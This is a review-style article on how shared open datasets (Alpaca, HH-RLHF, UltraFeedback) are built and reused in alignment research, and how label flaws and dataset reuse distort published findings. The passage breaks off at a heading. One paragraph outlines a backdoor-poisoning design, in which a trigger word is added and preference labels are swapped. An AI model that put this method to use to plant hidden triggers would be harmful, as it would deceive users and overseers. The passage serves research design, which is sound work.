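# Shared open fine-tuning datasets in academic alignment research

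## The datasets and the jobs they do in a research paper

Alignment researchers look for ways to make language models do what people want and to keep them from doing harm. In much of the academic work, they train an existing model further on a collection of examples and measure how its behaviour changes. Few groups gather the examples themselves. Most download a public dataset, very often one of the same three: Alpaca, from Stanford University; HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic; or UltraFeedback, from a group centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. A flaw in any of these datasets can therefore affect many studies, and their results may agree only because they share that flaw.

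### Instruction tuning and preference tuning

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. With only this training, it continues a text rather than answering the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from a large model at this stage, Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and facts about the calendar.

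Post-training is all training after this stage. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning, which teaches the model the request-and-answer format; preference tuning, which trains the model to match people's judgements of better and worse answers; and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Alpaca is used for instruction tuning, and HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are used for preference tuning.

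An instruction dataset pairs requests with answers for the model to imitate. A preference dataset gives two or more answers to each prompt, with a label for the better one. In a pair, researchers call the better answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". Two invented records show the difference:

| Kind of record | Field | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Request | Explain in one sentence why bread dough rises. |
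| Instruction | Answer to imitate | Yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps as bubbles. |
| Preference | Prompt | The leaves of my basil plant are turning yellow. What should I do? |
| Preference | Chosen | Feel the soil first. If it is wet, water less often and make sure the pot drains. |
| Preference | Rejected | Basil is a popular herb in Italian cooking. |

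Instruction tuning is usually done through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model to make the given answer in each record more probable. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) equates SFT with a classical method of imitating a demonstrator. The demonstrator is typically a human expert, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can also be a strong model such as GPT-4.

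OpenAI gathered both kinds of data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. Preference labels are judgements, so even screened labellers sometimes disagree.

Preference tuning needs a way to turn "this answer is better than that one" into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

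$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two answers to the same prompt, and the left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $a$. The rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$ are numbers for how good each answer is as a reply to that prompt. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. It is 0.5 if they are equal, about 0.73 if $r_a$ is higher by 1, and about 0.95 if $r_a$ is higher by 3.

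Nobody observes the rewards directly. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), researchers fit a reward model to the labelled pairs, then train the language model to score highly on it without drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. For any reward function, the best model under the drift penalty has a known form: its probability for an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ (with $r$ the answer's reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, the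 extra term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L = -\,\underset{D}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } g_y = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

$L$ is the loss, averaged over the records in the preference dataset $D$. In each record, $w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\log$ is the natural logarithm. $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to the record's prompt, and $\pi_0(y)$ is that probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The gain $g_y$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of answer $y$. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. Before training, the two models are identical, so both gains are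 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as $g_w$ rises relative to $g_l$.

The labels only determine where the two answers go in this formula. If a record has them the wrong way round, training pushes the model towards the worse answer. Rafailov and colleagues also show that training gives a pair more weight when the model's current ranking of the two answers disagrees with the label. This helps with hard examples, but a mislabelled pair therefore tends to affect a good model more than a correctly labelled pair does.

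### How the makers built the three datasets

Alpaca is the simplest of these datasets. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 requests and answers that people had written for an earlier project, self-instruct. They gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it generate similar requests and answers. This produced 52,000 instruction records for less than 500 dollars. Training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them took three hours and cost less than 100 dollars in computing. In a blind comparison judged by the five student authors, the new model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues released the data so that academics could run controlled comparisons on standard material. All 52,000 answers come from a single OpenAI model, and models trained on them pick up its traits, such as short replies.

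HH-RLHF (the "HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless") began with conversations between people and models. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic hired crowdworkers to chat with its models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, the worker picked one of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice or for help with a text, and picked the more helpful and honest answer. Workers on the red-teaming task tried to draw out something harmful, and picked the *more* harmful answer. The red-teaming conversations therefore tend to get more harmful as they go on, and training for harmlessness has to treat the answer the worker didn't pick as the better one. Anthropic largely let the workers decide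 what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and dropped comparisons in which a worker reported only the weakest preference.

The paper reports about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming, a ratio of nearly three to one. Rafailov and colleagues put the total somewhat higher, at 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a pair of answers. Bai and colleagues argued for sharing such data as the easiest way to let other groups validate results. Sharing does help others repeat an experiment, but repeating it on the same data cannot show whether the result depends on that data.

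In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human labellers. They drew 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including user conversations with chatbots and the questions of TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. For each prompt they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models and including the Stanford group's Alpaca-7B. Each model answered under a short added instruction that stressed a quality such as honesty. GPT-4 then read the four answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. The resulting dataset contains 255,864 answers and just over a million scores.

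DPO needs pairs of answers, however, and UltraFeedback supplies sets of four. The version that many later papers train on comes from a team at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most public models and datasets. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) "binarized" the data. They averaged the scores of each answer, took the answer with the highest average as chosen, and drew one of the other three at random as rejected. They drew at random, rather than always rejecting the lowest-scored answer, because they wanted more variety and a harder training task. If the four averages are 4.75, 4.5, 3.0 and 1.5, the rejected answer is just as likely to be the 4.5 answer, which is nearly as good as the chosen one, as the 1.5 answer, which is far worse. The DPO loss treats the two cases alike. The procedure also keeps only one of the six possible pairs from each set of four answers.

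### Five jobs in a study

These datasets play different roles in research papers, and the effects a flaw can have depend on the role. To compare the roles, suppose that in each case one record in fifty has a harmful answer marked as the good one.

The most familiar role of these datasets is as training data for comparing methods. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on human labels for 30% of a dataset and used it to label the rest. They then gave more weight to the pairs on which the small model was confident. With DPO and two of its variants, on HH-RLHF, binarized UltraFeedback and a set of summaries, this beat training on the human labels. If the data had the invented flaw, every method would be trained on the same bad records, so all the models might come out slightly worse but rank in the same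 order. But a method that gives less weight to doubtful labels can help more when more labels are wrong, so an advantage like the one Afzali and colleagues report could shrink on cleaner data.

Datasets also supply held-out test records, which researchers keep out of training and use for measurement. Rafailov and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, then asked GPT-4 to compare their models' answers with the ones crowdworkers had chosen in its test portion. Cui and colleagues tested reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, counting how often a model agreed with the human label. Their reward model scored 66.7% when trained on UltraFeedback alone and 71.0% when the training mix also included other public preference data, some of it Anthropic's. On an OpenAI test set that had no counterpart in the mix, the same addition raised the score only from 65.1% to 65.2%. Much of the gain on Anthropic's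 pairs therefore seems to come from training on data from the same source. In a test of this kind, the invented flaw would give a reward model that ranked every pair correctly a score of only 98%.

A third use is as a supposedly harmless control. To test whether fine-tuning on dangerous material makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests, an experimenter needs a second copy of the model fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary material, often Alpaca. If one record in fifty is in fact harmful, the control model is also trained on some dangerous material, and the measured difference between the two models shrinks. Worse, the experimenter may conclude that ordinary fine-tuning damages safety, when a few hundred harmful records caused the damage.

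Some papers study the dataset itself. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave each UltraFeedback prompt two coordinates, the average quality of its four answers and how much that quality varied, and looked for labels that conflicted with an independent score. They also trained models on only the third of the prompts whose answers were good and similar in quality. Under SimPO, a relative of DPO, one model trained on that third won 25.2% of its comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval, against 17.5% for the full dataset. Under DPO the full dataset stayed slightly ahead, and on a second dataset with human labels the differences were tiny. In this kind of research, a flaw in the dataset would be a discovery, but Lee and colleagues and others who do this work risk mistaking a peculiarity of one dataset for a property of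 preference data in general.

Last, researchers can use a dataset for a poisoning experiment, in which they deliberately add or alter material, called poison, to change what a model learns. A researcher might add an odd word to the prompts in a small share of HH-RLHF's pairs and swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. If the trained model behaves badly only when the odd word appears, it has a backdoor, and the word is the trigger. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Researchers who use this design assume that the rest of the data is clean. If one record in fifty were already harmful, some of the bad behaviour would come from the original data, and a researcher who did not also test a model trained on the unaltered dataset would wrongly attribute it to the poison.

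In each of these roles, a flawed dataset damages a published claim rather than a model that someone uses. A company that trains a chatbot on records praising harmful answers may pass those answers on to its customers, but it can test for the problem and retrain. Most models in academic experiments never have customers. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because they had not built adequate safety measures, and later closed its public demonstration. The lasting result of such work is a claim in a paper, for instance that one method beats another or that a certain kind of fine-tuning is safe, and other researchers build on it. A flaw that makes every model in a comparison equally worse harms anyone who uses them but leaves the ranking correct. A flaw too slight for any user to notice can reverse the ranking if the models are only a point or two apart.

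## How many papers use the same datasets, and why

A flaw in one of these datasets can do more harm if more papers rely on it, but there appears to be no published count of alignment papers by dataset. The only available evidence is indirect and comes from citations, downloads, uploaded models, and studies of how machine learning as a whole uses its data. It shows that HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback remain in wide use, though there is less evidence for Alpaca. The share of published findings that depends on any of these datasets cannot be determined from this evidence.

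### Citations, models and downloads

The best usage figures are for HH-RLHF. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that it had over 1,000 citations and that more than 200 models had been trained on it. They also examined 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, choosing those that Google Scholar ranked most relevant. Fewer than half were safety papers. Most of the 100 either used HH-RLHF as a benchmark for preference-learning methods or cited Bai and colleagues as background.

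Problems in a dataset don't affect a paper that cites it only as background. Bai and colleagues described a method for training an assistant as well as the HH-RLHF dataset, so an author can cite them for the method without using the data. Chehbouni and colleagues group background citations with papers that used the data, so their survey doesn't show how many papers trained on HH-RLHF. They also acknowledge that Google Scholar's ranking may have left out older and less cited papers, so their proportions may not hold for the rest of the thousand papers.

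The survey is more useful for showing which findings are vulnerable to errors in the data. Anthropic collected the data to make assistants helpful and harmless, but many researchers seem to use it as a standard set of human preferences for testing training methods. The same audit found many harmful or useless answers among those labelled harmless. Such errors could therefore distort conclusions about training algorithms, in papers whose readers are not thinking about safety.

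The figure of 200 models comes from a search on Hugging Face, which relies on uploaders to name their training data. Many of the results are not separate training runs. One alert in Hugging Face's *Discussion tracking new models trained on HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized* lists nine new models, but seven are the same chatbot, TenyxChat, at seven levels of compression, and an eighth is a converted copy of another existing model. The search also misses many models, since a student may train thirty for a paper and upload none of them.

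Download counts are even harder to interpret as a measure of popularity, because the Hugging Face listings cited here come from different dates and each covers only about a month. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic last updated in May 2023, had about 39,100 downloads in a June 2026 listing. Binarized UltraFeedback had 7,850 in an April 2025 listing, and Dolly-15k, an instruction dataset from Databricks, had 36,600 in an October 2026 listing.

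The way Hugging Face counts downloads adds to the uncertainty. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, the site treats all files fetched from one IP address within five minutes as a single download. A group that runs the same training script forty times in a week may therefore count as forty downloads, while a laboratory that keeps one shared copy counts as one. Requests that check a file without fetching it also count. Before September 2024 the site instead counted calls to its own Python loading function, so older and newer figures are not comparable. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* also warns that its download figures can include the same user more than once. The organisation that owns a dataset can pay for more detailed logs, so Anthropic could perhaps learn who downloads HH-RLHF, but outsiders cannot.

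### What recent papers train on

Individual papers give more direct evidence. *Ultra-DPO* (November 2026) trains on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and calls them "two widely-used preference datasets". *MAPES* (November 2026) trains on binarized UltraFeedback. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) trains on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and uses 1,000 examples from UltraFeedback as an outside test. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) draws 1,000 test examples from HH-RLHF, alongside three other preference datasets. An October 2026 survey by Zeng and colleagues lists HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback among the datasets that researchers often use to evaluate alignment algorithms. Anyone who looks for papers on these datasets will find some, so these examples show that the practice continues but not how common it is.

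Two papers can name the same dataset but train on different records. *MAPES* starts from binarized UltraFeedback and keeps 43,080 pairs that have complete ratings, an overall score favouring the chosen answer, and a manageable length. Sorting those pairs by the quality on which the chosen answer wins most clearly leaves 37,663, and balancing the groups reduces the training set to 21,828. A filter like this removes some faulty records along with sound ones, so a flaw in UltraFeedback may affect *MAPES* less than a paper that trains on the full dataset.

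It is sometimes hard to tell which data a paper used. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) describes binarized UltraFeedback as 60,917 pairs in which the rejected answer is always the lowest-scored one. Tunstall and colleagues, who made the best-known version, chose the rejected answer at random, and Afzali and colleagues report 61,100 training pairs for that version. Either the description is mistaken or the paper used a different version. *TPMM-DPO* reports 169,000 pairs where it describes its helpfulness data, but that is the size of all of HH-RLHF, of which the helpfulness part is only about 73%.

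### Concentration in machine learning at large

Researchers have measured the use of datasets much more thoroughly across machine learning as a whole. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used Papers With Code, an online catalogue that linked papers to their datasets. They grouped 26,691 papers into 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, and computed a Gini coefficient for each task. Economists use this coefficient to measure inequality of income. Applied to datasets it is

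$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j} x_j}$$

where $n$ is the number of datasets in use for the task and $x_i$ is the number of papers that use dataset $i$. The numerator adds up the differences between every pair of datasets, counting each pair twice. $G$ is 0 if every dataset has the same number of papers, and it approaches 1 as a single dataset takes nearly all of them. Because the formula gives values that are too low when there are few datasets, Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by $n/(n-1)$.

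By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. For comparison, the study cites income coefficients of 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa. Adjusting for the size and age of each task, it estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language research, where its direction depended on the statistical model.

Two later studies found a similar imbalance. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, calculated that the most popular 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as the other 90% combined. Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DataFinder*, tagged the datasets in 17,495 papers. In language, vision, robotics and general machine learning, more than half of the papers using public data used at least one of their field's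 five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the tagged robotics papers used the same dataset, KITTI. Both studies relied on the Papers With Code catalogue, which is incomplete. If it leaves out obscure datasets, research would tend to look more concentrated than it is.

Alignment research is probably not very different, but these numbers do not transfer directly. Almost all of the papers behind them came out before Alpaca, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback existed. Koch and colleagues also mainly studied benchmarks, where everyone has to use the same test for scores to be comparable. Researchers have less need to use the same training data.

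*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open safety datasets. In the publications that accompanied 29 leading model releases, companies reported results on only 14 of these datasets, and six of the 14 appeared just once. The most popular, TruthfulQA, appeared in eight releases. These figures cover testing, and the review has little on training, since only six of the 144 datasets consist of good conversations written specifically to train a model. Still, the figures suggest that making more datasets is not enough to spread research over them.

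New datasets can also contain old ones. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from earlier datasets, up from 10 of 43 the year before. One of them, QHarm, comes entirely from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so a researcher who tests a finding on both QHarm and HH-RLHF might mistakenly think that two independent sources support it.

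### How a census of alignment papers would work

Other fields have shown that a proper count is feasible. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a review of research on educational data, identifies 172 datasets in 204 papers and records 286 separate uses. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) tallies which language models papers use and computes Gini coefficients for how unevenly that use is distributed across institutions and countries.

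For alignment, researchers would first define the population, for example every paper from 2025 and 2026 at the main machine learning and language conferences that fine-tunes a language model and makes a claim about its alignment. They would then draw a random sample, because taking the papers that Google Scholar ranks highest, as Chehbouni and colleagues did, would favour well-known work.

Software could do some of the sorting. Viswanathan and colleagues tagged a paper as using a dataset if it cited the work that introduced the dataset and named the dataset at least twice in sections on experiments or results. When they checked 200 of these tags by hand, 185 were right. But the rule misses some real uses, and it would work less well for Alpaca, because the dataset, the model trained on it and the AlpacaEval benchmark all have "Alpaca" in their names. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about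 LLMs?* (2025), which used a language model to extract results from papers, reports that different papers write the same dataset's name differently and that automatic matching too often failed to link them.

People would therefore have to read the papers, ideally two to each paper. They would record which job each dataset does, which version and how many records the paper uses, and whether its main claim also rests on other data. An invented sample of 20 papers shows what they might find:

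| Dataset | Papers that cite it | Papers that use it in an experiment | Papers that train on it to compare methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| HH-RLHF | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Alpaca | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Dataset D | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Dataset E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dataset F | 1 | 1 | 1 |

HH-RLHF has the most citations in this sample, but twice as many papers compare methods on UltraFeedback as on HH-RLHF. Experiments use the six datasets 24 times in total. The absolute differences in use between datasets add up to 124, counting each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is $G = 124/(2 \times 6 \times 24) = 0.43$, or 0.52 after correcting for the small number of datasets.

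A census should report the share of papers that use at least one of the top datasets alongside the coefficient, because the coefficient measures inequality between datasets, not how few there are. If all 24 uses were split evenly among UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Alpaca, $G$ would be 0, although every paper would depend on one of the three. Suppose that four papers in the invented sample use two of the top three and the other 16 papers use one dataset each. Then 16 of the 20 papers, or 80%, use at least one of the top three. That share would be very uncertain with only 20 papers. A random sample of 400 papers would estimate a share near one half to within about five percentage points.

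### Why researchers keep choosing them

One reason papers reuse datasets is to make their results comparable with earlier work. Researchers who propose an alternative to DPO have to show that it does better than DPO and other existing methods. If the published results for those methods come from UltraFeedback, researchers can test the new method on UltraFeedback and compare the results directly. If they use other data, they have to train and tune every earlier method again. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* chose its version of UltraFeedback "to be consistent with prior work". *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses binarized UltraFeedback, following the setup of Tunstall and colleagues. Chehbouni and colleagues likewise trained their models with the procedure and settings of Rafailov and colleagues in their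 audit of HH-RLHF.

Using the same dataset as other papers is often good scientific practice. If two methods train on the same records, a difference in their results cannot be due simply to different data. Koch and colleagues also consider some concentration on the same datasets necessary and healthy, because a community has to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it measures anything useful. But they argue that the prestige of good scores on a well-known dataset encourages researchers to use it even when another would suit the question better.

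Cost matters most for human preference data. Lambert writes that getting the most out of human data takes hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, detailed instructions for labellers, and usually a contract with a specialist company. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. An academic group that wants large-scale human comparisons has few alternatives to HH-RLHF, even though its answers come from models that are now years out of date.

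Cost explains much less of the reuse of Alpaca and UltraFeedback, which needed no human labellers. Alpaca cost under 500 dollars, so most groups could probably afford a new instruction dataset of the same size. They more likely keep using Alpaca because it is convenient and makes results comparable across papers.

Software makes it even easier to choose a widely used dataset. The PyTorch project's fine-tuning library, torchtune, includes a function called `alpaca_dataset`. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.datasets._alpaca* shows that this function loads the original Stanford data unless the user names another source. To get a cleaned version of Alpaca, a user has to know about and choose a second function, `alpaca_cleaned_dataset`. The library also passes on training settings. By default, it trains the model to reproduce the request along with the answer, and its documentation for this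 setting points to alpaca-lora, an earlier fine-tuning project.

Shared recipes probably spread the use of UltraFeedback in the same way. The tracking discussion on Hugging Face lists models trained on the binarized version that three accounts uploaded under the same name, "zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora". Most likely, all three ran the same published recipe, including its dataset. We don't know how many research papers start this way, and a library's default doesn't affect researchers who override it.

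### Whether maths problems have changed the pattern

Since 2025, much post-training research has turned to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics. This shift could have spread research over a wider range of data or given it a new set of default datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (2026), which studies which post-training datasets draw on earlier ones, offers some evidence. Among the maths datasets it covers, later datasets drew most often on MATH (19 times), GSM8K (14) and NuminaMath-CoT (13), followed by two with six each. MATH and GSM8K both date from 2021, before any of the three alignment datasets.

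These are counts of datasets built from other datasets, not of papers, so they cannot show whether research as a whole has become more or less concentrated. They do suggest that maths research has its own default datasets. A new training algorithm does not always come with new data. *Ultra-DPO*, for example, runs two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. It seems more likely that a second group of default datasets has joined the first than that the concentration has gone away. Checking answers with a program removes the disagreements between labellers that affect preference data, but if the stored answer to a popular maths problem is wrong, every model trained on it will be rewarded for the same mistake.

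## How a flaw in shared data becomes an error in a finding

Suppose forty papers compare the same two training methods using the same preference dataset, and nearly all find that one method is better. How strongly their agreement supports that finding depends on how much of each result comes from the dataset, though readers would normally take so much agreement as strong evidence.

### Forty papers on one dataset

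A simple model splits the effect that paper $i$ measures into three parts:

$$y_i = \theta + u + n_i$$

Here $y_i$ might be the new method's lead over the old one, in points. The true effect $\theta$ is the average lead over all the datasets on which the comparison would make sense. The dataset effect $u$ is how much this dataset raises or lowers the lead in every paper that uses it. The noise $n_i$ is specific to each paper and comes from its random seed, test prompts and settings.

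The noise from random seeds can be large. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained the same DPO model with three random seeds and compared each copy with one fixed DPO model. The win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 7.8 points on a set of only 80 prompts.

Averaging many papers makes their separate noise terms cancel, but $u$ is the same in all of them and stays at full size. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of $u$ from one dataset to another and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the average of $N$ papers on one dataset has variance

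$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Averaging more papers that use the same dataset reduces the error specific to each paper but not the error that comes from the dataset. Suppose each error has a standard deviation of 2 points. A single paper's result then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the average of forty papers 2.02, and the average of four thousand 2.00. Estimating the precision of the forty-paper average from how much the papers differ gives a standard error of only 0.3 points, because an error shared by all the papers does not make them differ. If the true effect is zero and the dataset adds 2 points, the papers will average about 2 with an apparent margin of error of 0.6, so an effect that does not exist will look beyond doubt.

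The same model gives the number of independent studies, each on its own dataset, that would be as informative as the forty papers. Let $r = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ be the share of a single result's variance that is due to the dataset. A set of $K$ independent studies has variance $(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/K$. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for $K$ gives the effective number of studies:

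$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

With $N=40$ and $r=0.5$, this is $40/20.5$, or about 2. Adding papers barely helps, because the number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here. Spreading the same forty papers evenly over four datasets helps much more. Each group of ten is worth $10/5.5$, or about 1.8 studies, and the four groups together are worth about 7.

| Share of variance due to the dataset ($r$) | 40 papers on one dataset | 10 papers on each of four datasets |
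|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The right value of $r$ for alignment research is unknown and surely differs between questions. It can't be estimated from papers that all use one dataset, because estimating $\tau^2$ requires running the same comparison on several datasets. The model is also a simplification. Papers that filter a dataset differently don't have exactly the same $u$, and papers that start from the same base model or use the same model judge share other errors that the formula leaves out.

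### The same argument in the psychology of language

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, made this argument about his own field in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). In an experiment on whether people read nouns faster than verbs, fifty people might read the same twenty nouns and twenty verbs. If the nouns happen to be easy, all fifty people will read them faster, and testing another five hundred will only make the experimenter more certain about those forty words. The usual statistical test treated the participants as a sample from a larger population, but the words as if no others existed. In alignment research, papers correspond to the participants and datasets to the words, so more papers using the same datasets only make researchers more certain about those datasets.

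Clark's remedy combined two tests. $F_1$ checks whether an effect holds across participants, and $F_2$ checks whether it holds across words. His combined statistic, $\min F' = F_1F_2/(F_1+F_2)$, is large only if both are large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, checked these tests on simulated experiments. In extreme cases, $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. But the combined test was very conservative when the words differed little, so it would miss real effects.

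Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) went further in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. They acknowledged Clark's profound influence on how psychologists analyse such data, but thought that many had misunderstood him. As Schuurman (2011) summarises their case, the bias is serious if experimenters draw the words for each condition independently and at random, but they often match the words in the two conditions instead, or rotate them so that every word appears in both. Careful matching or rotation removes most of the bias, and the simple test across participants is then enough.

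Researchers have since applied the argument to brain imaging. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* found that important effects shrank once the analysis treated the pictures or sounds in an experiment, as well as the participants, as a sample. This was likely because the experiments used many participants but few stimuli.

The critics' point about matching matters for alignment research because two methods compared on one dataset are matched as strictly as possible, since both train on exactly the same records. Any effect the dataset has equally on both methods cancels out of the difference between their results. The dataset effect $u$ in a comparison is therefore only the part that differs between the methods.

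### Common and differential error

Suppose that on clean data method A scores 60 and method B scores 62. Wrong labels can lower these scores in two ways:

| Training data | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Common error, costing each method 3 points | 57 | 59 | +2 |
| Differential error, costing A 1 point and B 5 | 59 | 57 | −2 |

Common error leaves the order intact, but differential error reverses it in every paper that uses the data. If each paper also had its own noise of 2 points, about 34 of 40 papers would put A ahead. The other six would have the right answer, but most readers would attribute their results to chance.

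Wrong labels harm some training methods more than others. Cho and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of UltraFeedback's pairs, trained a small model on the altered data with several methods, and compared each resulting model with one trained by DPO on the original data. Two of the methods, ROPO and Dr.DPO, are designed to withstand bad labels. With 5% of pairs swapped, ROPO won 56% of comparisons and Dr.DPO won 51%. With 30% swapped, ROPO still won 57%, but Dr.DPO won only 34%. The test had just 80 prompts, so the gap between the two methods at 5% could easily be chance, but the gap at 30% is unlikely to be.

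The harm a flaw does also depends on the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how training on each preference pair would change a model's performance on held-out pairs, and found that a pair that helps one model can harm another. A comparison between two base models can therefore be misleading even if both use the same training method.

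### What flipped labels do to a preference

The simplest kind of label error is a flip, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same chance $e$ of being flipped. Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. A record can show $a$ as the winner in two ways. Either the labeller preferred $a$ and the label is intact, which has probability $(1-e)p$, or the labeller preferred $b$ and the label is flipped, which has probability $e(1-p)$. The sum is the preference that appears in the data:

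$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $e=0.2$, a true preference of 0.9 appears as 0.74. The formula moves every preference towards 0.5 but never past it, as long as $e$ is below one half. With enough data, a model can still learn which answer is better, but it will underestimate how strongly that answer is preferred. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that DPO on such data trains the model towards a reward gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ instead of the correct $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the example, the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

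A weaker signal also takes more data to detect. Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO, a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate $e$. In their analysis, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs to guarantee the same quality as DPO with clean labels.

| Flip rate $e$ | A preference of 0.9 appears as | Reward gap DPO aims for | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
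| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |

Real label errors are not spread evenly across a dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that labellers typically disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Ambiguity alone makes a label nearly random, which wastes the record but doesn't mislead the model, whereas a consistent bias does. Suppose the flip rate is 5% for three quarters of the pairs and 65% for the rest, perhaps because labellers favoured confident wording in those pairs. The average flip rate is 20%. But in the biased quarter, an answer that people truly prefer 90% of the time appears to be preferred only 38% of the time. The worse answer therefore seems better, and more data from the same source will only reinforce the error. An overall error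 rate thus reveals little about whether a dataset can produce false findings.

### Experiments with random noise

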